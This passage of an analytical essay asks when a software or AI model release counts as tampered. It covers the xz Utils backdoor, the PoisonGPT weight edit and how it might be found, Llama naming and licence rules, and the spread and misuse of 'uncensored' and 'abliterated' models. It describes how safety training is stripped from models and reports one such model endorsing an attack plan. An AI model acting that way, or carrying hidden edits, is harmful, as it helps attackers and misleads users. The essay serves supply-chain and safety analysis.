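The 86% is the share of Zhou and Jiang's malware sample that was repackaged, not the share of repackaged apps that were malware. They started from known malware, so their sample could not include harmless repackaged apps, such as an unofficial translation of a game. Without knowing how many harmless ones existed, nobody can use the 86% to work out how likely a repackaged app is to be malicious. A hub that treated every re-uploaded model as an attack would be confusing the same two proportions.

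Android also requires each app to be digitally signed, but developers can create their own signing keys. If the genuine app is already on a phone, Android won't install a repackaged copy as an update, because the attacker doesn't have the original developer's key. On a phone without the genuine app, the repackaged copy can be installed normally. The signature helps Android check whether an update comes from the same developer, but not whether that developer is honest. Signed models would have the same limitation.

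These apps count as tampered under both the attribution view and the concealment view, but concealment explains more of the harm. Even if an attacker had released a repackaged game under their own name and labeled it unofficial, players would not have known that it sent expensive text messages.

Even a careful user who goes to the official website can get a trojanized copy. LWN, the site that published Willis's article, reported in the same issue that attackers had broken into the website of Linux Mint, another version of Linux. They had changed it to point to a backdoored copy. As far as the project knew, the attack affected only one edition, on one day, and people who had used a direct link or a torrent were safe. A defender of the attribution view can still explain this case, because Linux Mint's developers neither made nor approved the backdoored copy.

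### The xz Utils backdoor

That defence doesn't work for xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely by himself. From about 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements, gained his trust and became a second maintainer who could publish releases. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, both with a backdoor.

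On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the standard way to log in to a server remotely. Jia Tan put the compiled malicious code in the public repository, disguised as test data. The script that extracted this code and built it into the program was only in the packaged release files, which Linux projects download to make their own versions, so someone who read the repository would have missed the script.

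Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor publicly on 29 March 2024. By then, the affected versions had reached several test versions of Linux, but not the stable releases of the major projects.

A release can be tampered with even if its attribution is true. The backdoored xz releases were official and came from an authorized maintainer, Jia Tan, so the name on them was correct. Jia Tan was probably an invented person, but many honest open-source programmers use pseudonyms, and users were relying on the xz project, which had given Jia Tan the right to publish. The backdoor would have been just as bad if Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, had written it under his own name.

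Licence terms would not have helped either. The licence for xz's compression library has practically no conditions, and even the LaTeX Project Public License (LPPL), which has strict rules on marking changes, exempts a program's current maintainer from them. The maintainer can modify and distribute the work "without restriction", and the results count as updated versions. Someone can also become a maintainer by agreement with an existing one, much as Jia Tan did. These rules are sensible, because maintainers couldn't get much done if they had to label each of their own updates as unofficial. But they depend on users being able to trust the maintainer, and Jia Tan exploited that trust.

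Concealment is the simplest explanation of what was wrong with the two releases. Jia Tan knowingly hid a backdoor that users would certainly have wanted to know about. The intent view also gives the right answer, since nobody disguises malicious code as test data by accident. But nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or what they planned to do with the access, and programmers could recognize the backdoor and withdraw the releases without knowing either.

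Someone could tamper with a model without imitating its developer's name. If an employee with the right to publish secretly altered a checkpoint before its official release, the namespace would be genuine and the file's hash would match the one on the developer's page.

### What carries over to models

The labelling rules carry over easily to models. A publisher can mark a derivative as modified, name its base model and link to the original, and some model licences already require a modification notice. Adapters, which load on top of a model, are roughly equivalent to patch files. Publishing only an adapter leaves the base model unchanged, so users can get the base from its developer, check its hash and compare its answers with and without the adapter.

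Users can't read an adapter the way programmers can read a patch. A standard tool can list every line that differs between two versions of a program. Mozilla's engineers could look at Debian's changes and see that one fixed a security hole and another changed where Firefox stored its files. Subtracting one model's weights from another's gives a list of possibly billions of numbers. It shows which parts of the model changed and by how much, but not which answers will be different.

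The PoisonGPT edit is about as simple as a weight change can be, and even this would be hard to interpret. A layer in a language model multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a matrix of weights, W. The edit adds a column u multiplied by a row vᵀ, so the new matrix is

W′ = W + uvᵀ.

The layer's output therefore changes by

W′x − Wx = (v · x)u,

where v · x is a single number that measures how strongly the input matches v. If v · x is close to zero, the edit has almost no effect. If it is large, the edit pushes the output in the direction u.

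An investigator with both models can find the edit, uvᵀ, by subtracting one model's weights from the other's, and so knows what kind of x will trigger it. But x is a list of thousands of numbers that the model calculates from a prompt, and these numbers aren't labelled with subjects such as "moon landing". The investigator has to run many prompts through the model and see which give a large v · x. This is more efficient than judging answers one by one because it shows where the edit is active, but it works only if some prompts are about the right subject. Ordinary fine-tuning is even harder to investigate because it changes many matrices at once, and each change affects the inputs to later layers.

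Outsiders can also check software through reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. If the published program differs from what other people get, someone has to explain the difference. This would expose an attack like XcodeGhost, because a clean copy of Xcode would produce an app without the malicious code. This check generally doesn't work for models because, as Huynh and Hardouin pointed out, repeating the training almost never gives the same weights.

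Quantizing a model, or merging models by averaging their weights, is usually a fixed calculation, so an outsider can often repeat the work and compare hashes if the publisher names the base model, the tool and the settings. A match is good evidence that the publisher added nothing to the weights, but it doesn't show that the base model was safe. Repeating the quantization of one of the tampered models from *Mind the Gap* would produce a model that writes the same insecure code. Reproducible builds have the same weakness, because anyone who rebuilt xz from its official release files would have rebuilt the backdoor too.

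Few users read the source code of anything they install, and the people who packaged xz for Linux missed the backdoor. Freund found it because he noticed a delay, and people usually discover problems in models the same way, through a change in behaviour. But Freund could trace the delay to particular files, and other programmers could then analyse the code to learn what else it did. Someone who catches a model giving one false answer usually has no comparable way to find out which other answers the same change affected.

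A notice that just reads "modified" is much less useful on a model than on a program. Users of a GPLv3 program can find the details in the source code, but people who download a model depend on the publisher to describe what changed. The LPPL's requirement to describe each change is a better pattern for model cards, although a publisher can describe how the model was changed much more completely than how it now behaves.

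## Whether a derivative's name misleads about its maker

Suppose a model on Hugging Face is named Llama-3.3-Claims-Helper. Some readers will take "Llama" as an open acknowledgment that somebody started from Meta's model. Others will take it as a brand and conclude that Meta made the model, or at least approved it.

There are good reasons to include the original model's name in a derivative's name. It tells users roughly how much memory the model needs, how to format their prompts and which published tests are relevant. Leaving it out can let a publisher pass off another developer's work as their own. But a famous name also helps the publisher advertise the derivative, and the original developer gets the blame if the derivative turns out badly. Open-source programmers wanted modified software marked for much the same reason, to avoid blame for other people's changes, and Mozilla kept tight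 control of the name Firefox. Meta's Llama licence, by contrast, requires outside developers to use the Llama name in the names of their derivatives.

### What the licences require

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires people who publish a model made with Llama to credit Llama in three ways. They must put "Llama" at the beginning of the model's name and prominently display "Built with Llama" on a related website, user interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. They must also keep a text file called "Notice", containing a set sentence about the licence and Meta's copyright. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has the same requirements, with the version number changed.

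The wording for Llama 3 was different. Mitchell, in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, compared the licences that Meta issued in April and July 2024 and found several changes that matter here:

- Under the Llama 3 licence, a derivative's name had to begin with "Llama 3" and the display had to be "Built with Meta Llama 3". Meta shortened these to "Llama" and "Built with Llama". Mitchell guesses that Meta wanted the brand to suggest a community more than a vendor, which would fit the credit reading. A side effect is that a name can now follow the rule without showing which generation of Llama the model came from.
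- The display rule for Llama 3 covered products that use Llama, while the one for 3.1 covers products that contain it. An app that sends questions to a Llama model on another company's servers uses Llama but arguably doesn't contain it.
- Meta dropped a ban on using Llama or its outputs to improve other large language models. However, the naming rule in 3.1 covers any published model that someone trained on Llama's outputs.

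Because of the rule on outputs, a required name can mislead readers about a model's ancestry. Suppose someone fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on answers written by Llama 3.3. All the starting weights came from Alibaba, but Meta's rule still requires a name beginning with "Llama", and Alibaba's terms for that model don't require "Qwen" in the name. Most readers would guess the wrong base model. The publisher could prevent this with a clumsy but accurate name such as Llama-Taught-Qwen2.5-7B.

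The notice file also leaves a gap, because its required sentence names only Meta. A publisher could follow all three rules without saying that they changed the weights, even though the licence makes them the owner of their changes.

Unlike Meta's licence, Apache 2.0 lets publishers choose any name for a derivative, but they must put prominent notices of the change on files they modify and pass on the licence and existing notices. They get no right to use the developer's trademarks beyond what is customary for describing where the work came from. The MIT licence only requires people to keep its copyright and permission notice. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025), which compares common licences, lists a no-endorsement condition in the BSD licence. The usual version forbids people to promote a derivative with the original developer's name unless they have written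 permission, whereas Meta requires roughly that kind of promotion.

The Apache License's rule that modified files must carry a notice suits source code better than weights. A programmer can write a comment at the top of a changed source file. Common weights formats have room for a short text in the header, but hardly anyone would look there. The model card is the sensible place for the notice, though a strict lawyer might object that the notice is then not in the modified file itself.

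Models in the same family can have different licences, so the family name alone doesn't settle which rules apply. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a technical paper on experiments with several open-weight models, lists the licence of each. The 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 are under Apache 2.0, but the 3-billion version has a research licence for non-commercial use. Google released Gemma 2's code under Apache 2.0 and its weights under Google's own terms, so someone who reads only the code's licence would be wrong about the weights. The paper mentions notices and use restrictions for derivatives of Gemma, and naming requirements only for derivatives of Llama.

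Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a different kind of display rule. Its licence is the MIT licence with one added clause, which a commenter quotes in the Hacker News discussion *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. A commercial product or service that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tune of K2.5 on Hugging Face doesn't have to display anything and can call it whatever they like.

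Moonshot had used the same thresholds for Kimi K2 in July 2025. Maffulli (2025) raised that clause on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?* "Badgeware" means software whose licence requires people to display the developer's badge. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a different licence, which Willison (2026) describes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

| Base model's terms | Rule about the derivative's name | Required display | Must the publisher give notice of changes? |
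|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Begins with "Llama 3" | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | No |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Begins with "Llama" | "Built with Llama" | No |
| Apache 2.0 | None | None | Yes, on modified files |
| MIT | None | None | No |
| Kimi K2.5's modified MIT | None | "Kimi K2.5", in large commercial products only | No |

People who modify Muse Glimmer, which Meta put under Apache 2.0, can leave Meta's brands out of the name.

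### A compulsory name and trademark law

Trademark law protects buyers from confusion about who made a product and, in the United States, about who sponsored or approved it. A small company that put a famous developer's brand at the front of its own product's name would normally risk a lawsuit.

Meta's licence lets publishers use the word "Llama", but "solely as required" by its rule on model names. They must follow Meta's brand guidelines, and any goodwill that the name earns belongs to Meta. The permission doesn't extend to the word "Meta". Read literally, it doesn't cover the required "Built with Llama" display either, because it refers only to the licence's sentence about model names. For that display, publishers presumably rely on a separate exception for customary use in describing Llama, and Meta would have little basis to sue them over something it requires.

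Permission from Meta protects the publisher from Meta, but doesn't affect what readers believe. Gore-Tex, a waterproof fabric, similarly lends its name to jackets from many clothing companies. Few hikers think the fabric's maker sewed the jacket, but they may well think it approved the jacket. They would be right, because the company tests the designs that carry its label. Meta does not test a derivative before its publisher puts "Llama" in the name.

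American courts expect trademark owners to control the quality of what others sell under their marks, and can treat a mark as abandoned if the owner doesn't. Meta has some control, since it can end a publisher's licence for breaking its acceptable-use rules. Whether or not this is enough for a court, "Llama" in the name of a stranger's model isn't evidence that Meta has looked at it, and someone new to the field would have no reason to suspect this.

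The law also lets people use a trademark without permission to refer to the owner's product. In a 1992 case about newspaper polls on the pop group New Kids on the Block, a federal appeals court set three conditions. The product must be hard to identify without the trademark, people must use no more of the trademark than they need, and they must do nothing else to suggest that the owner endorses them. The sentence "We fine-tuned this model from Llama 3.3" easily meets these conditions. It is less clear whether a product name beginning with "Llama" does, because people expect the start of a name to identify the maker.

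The naming rule credits Meta in the model's name, where readers are most likely to misunderstand the credit. A sentence on the model card is a better way to credit Meta without implying its approval. "Built with Llama" also works well, since it implies that someone other than Meta built the model.

### Three names for one edited Llama

Suppose Tarnwick, an imaginary insurance software company, fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to read claim forms. It publishes the fine-tuned model in its own namespace and considers three names for it.

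| Name | Does it follow Meta's naming rule? | Would people think Meta made these weights? | Does it show that someone changed the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes | Very likely | No |
| Claims-Reader-70B | No | No | No |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Tarnwick-Claims-Finetune | Yes | Unlikely | Yes |

An exact copy of the original model's name is the most misleading. People who see a well-known model name in an unfamiliar namespace usually assume that the account is hosting a faithful copy. That is reasonable, since other accounts re-host Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* under its original name with no sign of having altered it. The namespace correctly identifies Tarnwick, but readers would see Tarnwick as the host and Meta as the maker. The namespace also tends to get lost. An engineer might copy the folder to a company server, and a colleague might later write in a report that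 the firm uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Yet this name follows the naming rule, because it begins with "Llama". Meta would have a better complaint under the trademark clause, which permits use of only the word that the naming rule requires. The clause makes an exception for customary use in redistributing Llama, but that would protect a faithful mirror more easily than an edited model with the same name. A good model card would help only the people who read it.

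The name "Claims-Reader-70B" plainly breaks the rule, but nobody would think from it that Meta made the model. Some readers might think Tarnwick trained the model from scratch. That would be a mistake about the base model, and Tarnwick could prevent it with one sentence on the card. Meta could still object to the name.

The long name is the best of the three. It can still mislead a newcomer into thinking that Meta and Tarnwick worked together, but it identifies the base, the publisher and the kind of change, and this information stays with the folder when someone copies it. NVIDIA's Llama-3_3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1_5 is a real name of roughly this kind. It begins with "Llama" and adds NVIDIA's own brand, Nemotron. NVIDIA (2025) also puts "Built with Llama" on the model's page and lists itself as the developer. The name doesn't show how NVIDIA changed the model, and "Nemotron" identifies the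 maker only to people who know the brand.

A name can break the rule through word order alone without defeating the rule's purpose. Perplexity's R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B has "Llama" near the end of its name rather than at the start. On a literal reading, that breaks the rule unless Meta agreed to it, but it seems unlikely to mislead anyone.

If breaching the terms made a release tampered, Claims-Reader-70B would be the suspicious name, and the exact copy would pass the naming rule. The attribution view instead treats the exact copy as suspicious and Claims-Reader-70B as acceptable, and that seems correct for users.

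### The request to rename watt-tool-70B

watt-ai's *watt-tool-70B* is a fine-tune for using software tools, such as looking up a company's sales figures, over several turns of conversation. The first sentence of its model card names Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the base. A line further down gives Llama 3.1 instead, which is probably a slip.

In *Consider renaming the model*, a user called arnes pointed out that the name lacked "Llama" and quoted Meta's clause. The request was polite and slightly looser than the rule, since arnes asked only for "llama" somewhere in the name. Nobody had replied on the page by November 2025, and the model still had its old name in April 2026.

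On a plain reading, the name breaks Meta's rule. The card also lacks the words "Built with Llama", but this doesn't prove a second breach, because watt-ai could have put them on its website or in its documentation. Neither omission misleads people about who made the model, since the namespace and the name both point to watt-ai and the card credits Llama straight away.

The licence label was a more serious problem. watt-ai marked the repository as Apache 2.0, which would lead people to think they could ignore Meta's acceptable-use policy and its requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users get a separate licence. Another user later opened a discussion titled "License incompatibility" on the model's Hugging Face page. Such relabelling is common when models are built into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that 35.5% of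 the steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive clauses by switching to a permissive licence.

Other publishers can inherit an omission like watt-ai's. vital-ai's *Model Card* describes watt-tool-70B-awq, a copy of watt-tool-70B quantized with the "awq" method. vital-ai only added a suffix to the original name, so the copy's name has no "Llama" either. The card names watt-tool-70B as the base and doesn't mention Meta's model, but in this case the hub's model tree listed the Llama ancestors.

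### What researchers have measured

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many Llama derivatives follow the naming rule. Someone could easily make a rough count by listing the repositories that declare Llama 3 or a later version as their base and checking whether each name begins with "Llama". The count would miss publishers who don't declare a base, and they may also be less likely to follow the rule.

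The evidence about licence notices is better. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models labelled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD 3-clause licence. They used software that recognizes licence texts to search each repository's licence, notice and readme files. Only 4.2% of the models included the full text of the licence, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both.

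Model publishers as a whole probably do worse than these figures suggest. Jewitt and colleagues selected models with documented training data that GitHub projects were already using, and such models are probably better documented than most. They didn't count notices of modification. Even so, when about 24 in 25 permissively labelled models lack the licence text, a missing notice is very weak evidence that a publisher is hiding something. Jewitt and colleagues argue that such omissions leave users legally exposed. They may be right, but a developer who chose "MIT" from the hub's menu would struggle to claim they never meant to give permission.

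Names also don't reliably show what changed. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 releases and found 148 naming practices. Only 17% of the derivatives had a keyword in the name for the kind of change, such as fine-tuning or quantization. About 41% of changes to weight files did not appear in either the version naming or the documentation. A plain name is therefore not evidence enough to conclude that a model is unmodified.

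The best evidence on how people read model names comes from a survey of 108 Hugging Face users in *I see models being a whole other thing* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Asked what a model's name should contain, respondents most often chose the architecture (64%), the model's size (57%) and its task (53%).

Before their survey, the researchers sorted the parts of 200 model names into 12 categories, none of them for the maker. In Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they classed "Llama" as the architecture and "Meta" as "other". This suggests that specialists read "Llama" as a kind of model, which is also what it means in the name OpenLLaMA. But the classification is only the researchers' own, and none of their survey results shows whom users believe to be the maker.

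Jiang and colleagues also asked how people check whether a name is accurate. Of the 52 who answered, 36 read the model card or other information supplied with the model, and 24 inspected or ran the model. Neither check would help much with a name copied exactly, as Tarnwick's was. If Tarnwick had also copied Meta's card, reading it would reinforce the mistaken belief that Meta made the model. Inspecting the architecture would do the same, because an ordinary fine-tune has the same layers as its base.

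Lawyers in trademark cases often use surveys to measure confusion, and a similar survey would work for model names. Researchers could show one group the name Llama-3.3-Claims-Helper and another group Claims-Helper-70B, describe the model in the same words, and ask who made it and whether any other company had approved it. The difference in the share of each group that answered "Meta" would show how much confusion the word "Llama" causes. The survey would need to include newcomers. About 70% of Jiang and colleagues' respondents had published models themselves, so they already knew that people outside Meta can put "Llama" in a name.

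## Whether an honest label is enough when safety training has been removed

Many publishers who remove a model's safety training say so, often in the name of the derivative. Some people hold that a model sold as "uncensored" deceives nobody, because downloaders get what the label describes. Others reply that only the downloader sees the label. If the downloader builds the model into a companion app, the app's users may not know that someone removed its safety training. If one of those users runs a scam with the model's help, the victim won't see the label.

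Both sides can be right, since they are talking about different people. Someone who downloads the model can read the label. Someone who uses an app built on the model relies on the model without reading the label, and the victim of a scam carried out with the model neither reads the label nor relies on the model.

### What "uncensored" tells the downloader

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested whether models like these match their labels. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated" and found 8,608 repositories, then gave the same 50 prompts to 20 modified models from that set and, for comparison, 5 unmodified ones.

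DeepSeek-R1 drafted the prompts and Sokhansanj edited them. The prompts asked for such things as election disinformation, help with crimes and ways to evade regulations. All but three were plain requests with no trick to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each response complied. On a sample of 300 responses, its judgments matched Sokhansanj's own 99.7% of the time.

On average, the unmodified models complied fully or partly with 19.2% of the prompts (about 10 out of 50), and the modified models with 80.0% (about 40 out of 50). The labels are therefore broadly true.

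The labels are not precise, though. On average, the modified models still failed to comply with a fifth of the prompts, and some complied much more often than others. They complied least often with requests for biased or stereotyped content. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion, so size did not reliably predict compliance.

The 80.0% figure doesn't describe all 8,608 repositories, because Sokhansanj picked models that appeared to be modified and favoured the largest and newest in each family. Some prompts tested Chinese rules on subjects such as social stability, and many people outside China would see nothing unsafe in answering them. A model could therefore score higher partly by discussing politics more freely, as R1 1776 does.

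"Abliterated" is the usual label for models whose makers edited the weights directly. People who follow the field sometimes treat it as a stronger claim than "uncensored". NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, says that uncensored models are less likely to refuse, while abliterated models have no guardrails (NCITE, 2026).

A test by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, doesn't support such a sharp distinction. They gave models 55 harmful prompts and counted the responses that contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases. Abliterated models answered 68.03% of the prompts, compared with 12.51% for the models they came from. Models uncensored by training answered 77.58%, compared with 20.61% for their originals. There were only 12 models of each kind, and a useless reply without a refusal phrase counted as an answer, so the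 test doesn't prove that training removes more refusals. It does show that a model labelled "abliterated" may still refuse some prompts.

Removing refusals can also change other behaviour. Abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model were tested on weekly predictions of whether Polish shares would rise or fall, a task no model refused. Their predictions were more optimistic than those of the original models by 12.2 and 7.4 percentage points, respectively. Someone using such a model to assess investments would want to know this but wouldn't guess it from the label.

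### What a keyword search misses

Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", so the search could pick up an interactive-fiction model that still has all its safety training. It would also miss a model whose safety training had been removed if the model's page used none of the terms. The 8,608 figure is therefore the number of repositories that matched the search terms, and we can't use it to tell how many publishers hide the removal.

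Lin and colleagues tried to get around this by following the links between models. For example, the page for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B has no information on whether the model has safeguards, but it lists a training dataset known to contain harmful material, and the model's base was uncensored. The researchers inferred from this that ToxicHermes was probably uncensored too. When they tested it, it answered 92.73% of the harmful prompts.

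They automated this reasoning in three steps:

1. They drew a graph with a point for each model and dataset, and an arrow from each one to anything that someone had made from it.
2. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored, the same number as safety-trained, and 171 datasets as harmful, stripped of refusals or moderated.
3. They trained a neural network to classify each model from the text on its page and from what the graph showed about its neighbours.

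The network classified 11,598 of 17,104 candidates as uncensored. On the labelled models, it was right 98.85% of the time, compared with 74.18% for keyword matching. Keyword errors include safety-trained models wrongly flagged as well as uncensored models missed, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure what share of uncensored models keywords miss.

The paper is weaker evidence about unlabelled models than its method suggests. Of the 17,104 candidates, 15,732 came from searches for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work), and most of the others from searches for well-known model names. A model with its safety training removed, an innocent name and an empty page would probably have been missed. Lin and colleagues found that 16.52% of the uncensored models carried Hugging Face's mark for content that isn't suitable for everyone, but a model without that mark may still have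 "uncensored" in its name. They give no figure for how many models had no explicit label.

Their definition of "uncensored" is also broader than "safety-removed", because it covers any model without proper safeguards. The list includes Mistral 7B and GPT-J-6B, which had no safety training. Mistral 7B alone had nearly 20 million downloads. The ten most downloaded models on the list, most of them general-purpose, account for almost half of its downloads, so the download total is a poor measure of demand for models whose safeguards have been removed.

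### Why the counts differ

Most of the published counts are of different things.

| Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face |
| July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including quantized copies and models that never had any |
| September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories that match Sokhansanj's keywords |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face |
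| September 2026 | More than 5,000 | Abliterated models, according to NCITE |
| September 2026 | More than 15,000 | A specialist catalogue's list, with every quantization and repackaged copy |

The figures for 2024 and May 2026 come from WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR. They are the best evidence of growth because they cover the same label on the same hub. The tenfold rise in about two years is far faster than the hub's ordinary growth would explain. Even so, 6,000 is only about one in 500 of Hugging Face's repositories. The report also cites NCITE's finding that abliterated models now outnumber those whose guardrails people removed in other ways.

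The specialist catalogue lists each quantized copy of a model separately, and one popular model can have a dozen. It also lists some fine-tunes. Its figure of 15,000 therefore doesn't mean that the number more than doubled over the summer. Quantized copies can make up most of such a count. Lin and colleagues attribute about three quarters of their 11,598 models to compression, nearly all of it quantization, and only 548 to abliteration itself.

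NCITE's "more than 5,000" is lower than the May figure, but the number may not have fallen, because both figures are minimums and NCITE doesn't explain how it counted. NCITE also reports zero abliterated models in 2023, but that figure covers only one technique, and people were already publishing models under the name "uncensored" that year.

Because so many of these releases are copies, a few accounts largely determine what downloaders learn. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts supplied 85.8% of the tracked downloads. The busiest, mradermacher, had published 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories. If an account like that leaves out warnings when it converts models, they will be missing from hundreds of pages.

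### Why people make them

Security work is the reason professionals most often give for using models without safety training. Security Boulevard's *What is an Uncensored Model and Why Do I Need It* (2025), an article on a trade site, argues that guardrails make many models less useful for cybersecurity. A cautious model may refuse to tell an analyst what a piece of malware does. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that uncensored models can help catch criminals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack.

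Other people are tired of models that refuse harmless requests, or want to write fiction that ordinary models refuse to write. Fiction seems to be the larger market. Going by their tags and descriptions, 3,446 of the models that Lin and colleagues found were for adult role-play, 2,369 for adult storytelling, and 413 for offensive cybersecurity, with some models in more than one group.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for making these models, objects on principle. He told NPR that very few companies decide what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would make their power permanent. His first point is about who should decide what is acceptable, so one can accept it and still think some refusals are worth keeping.

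### What the evidence of misuse shows

Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, including 37 that offered adult role-play and 10 that offered hacking or malicious code. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Some advertised ready-made services, and in others, experienced users explained how to build a substitute at home.

The researchers class all adult role-play and storytelling as malicious, which is too broad. Two adults, or an adult and a model, can write an explicit story together without wronging anyone. Some of the material the researchers describe is much worse, including role-play about the sexual abuse of children, and putting both in one category makes it hard to tell how much of the activity is harmful. They also looked at 229 open-source applications that used uncensored models. Most had benign purposes, such as processing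 documents, and only 14 fell into their malicious categories.

Some of the best-known criminal uses don't depend on removing safety training. The sellers of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, claimed that it ran on GPT-J-6B, which had no safety training to remove. Ordinary chatbots with their guardrails in place have also helped people plan mass violence, according to WXXI News.

The evidence of terrorist use is mostly anecdotal. Someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for attacking a building. On 1 September 2026, NCITE let members of Congress and their staff try abliterated models. One staffer got a step-by-step plan for an attack and then asked the chatbot whether to go through with it, and it replied, "Yes, you should." The demonstration is good evidence of how a model can behave, but not of how many people use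 one this way.

Misuse of these models is hard to measure because they run on people's own computers, where the developer can't see the prompts. The small number of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

### How a companion app lost the label

Muah.AI is a web application for erotic role-play with more than 14,000 active users. It offered models called "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Lin and colleagues found from users' discussions on Discord that these were two renamed models from the Dolphin family.

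Dolphin's maker fine-tuned models from Mistral and Meta and openly described the results as uncensored. An account called QuantFactory then published quantized copies with names like dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b-GGUF, which identify the family, version and base model, so anyone who looked up the name could find out what they were getting. The label was lost when Muah.AI replaced that name with one that nobody could look up.

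The new names hid where the models came from, and Lin and colleagues believe the company intended this. That isn't certain, because companies often give models simple names so that they can replace one without confusing their customers.

The renaming probably misled Muah.AI's users less than it first appears. Users could still tell from "NSFW" that the model produced sexual content, and people who pay for erotic role-play expect a model that agrees to it. But they couldn't tell from the name that the model might also be unusually willing to help with a crime or encourage self-harm. They also couldn't look up other people's tests of it.

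The loss would matter more in a product that gave users no hint of it. If a small company put the same model into a homework helper for teenagers and called it "Study Assistant", parents would reasonably assume it had the safeguards they know from ordinary chatbots. Hunter worries less about the information such models give out than about their encouragement, especially for someone with few other people to talk to. A lonely 15-year-old would rely on the model as much as any downloader, without ever having seen the label.

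The company would have no excuse if it had read a model card like the one for *Qwen3-14B-abliterated*. The publisher, huihui.ai, recommends the model for research and controlled testing, advises against using it in products for the public, and urges people to monitor its output. An app developer who ignores this advice and renames the model conceals what the publisher disclosed. This suggests that the homework helper wrongs its users but the release on the hub does not.

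Critics can answer that the publisher knew the label would be lost, since this is common enough to be foreseeable. Lin and colleagues could identify the models behind only 65 of 188 web applications that seemed to offer uncensored text. Of the 52 that turned out to use uncensored models, they identified the models in 30 by monitoring network traffic, which hardly any customer would do. The huihui.ai card also makes users "solely responsible for any consequences", so the publisher leaves the safeguards to people it can't supervise.

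This is a fair criticism of the card's effectiveness, but it doesn't make the card dishonest. The publisher could reduce the risk by putting the warning in the model's name, where it is harder to overlook, or by requiring anyone who offers the model as a service to tell users that its safeguards are gone. But an app developer can ignore a condition as easily as a recommendation, and any honest publisher can have customers who mislead their users. If a customer's dishonesty made a release tampered, Dolphin's status would depend on what Muah.AI did with it afterwards.

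### People who never see a label

An accurate label does not help people such as a pensioner who receives a scam email written with the model. The pensioner's complaint is that the model helped the scammer, and it would be the same if the publisher had hidden the removal of safety training.

An accurate label on a tin of lead paint could inform the painter who bought it, but not the children who later swallowed flakes of the paint. Governments restricted lead paint because it poisoned people, and they didn't need to show that anyone had lied about it. The case for restricting a model whose safety training has been removed can likewise depend on what the model helps people do, how easily they could get that help elsewhere, and what legitimate users would lose.

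A release can be dangerous or deceptive without being both. A model that gives accurate instructions for an attack is dangerous even if it is honestly labeled "Uncensored". A tiny model with very limited abilities is hardly dangerous without its refusals, but publishing it as the unmodified original is deceptive. Calling both releases tampered would hide that they have different problems.

Treating labeled and unlabeled releases the same would also give publishers a reason to drop the label. Disclosing that a model's safety training has been removed is largely up to the publisher, who would then have little to gain from doing so. A plain name would keep the model out of keyword searches like Sokhansanj's. People who want such models would probably still find them through forums and word of mouth, but a company choosing a model for its homework helper could pick one up by accident.

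## Whether hiding the base model counts as tampering

A publisher can build on a famous developer's model and release the result under only its own name, without mentioning the original. The imaginary insurance company Tarnwick would have done this if it had called its Llama fine-tune Claims-Reader-70B and not mentioned Llama on the model card. People would know whom to blame for the model, but they would credit Tarnwick with work that Meta did.

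Many companies have the opportunity to hide a base model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. That figure probably excludes hidden derivatives, because the site relies mainly on publishers to declare which model theirs is based on.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

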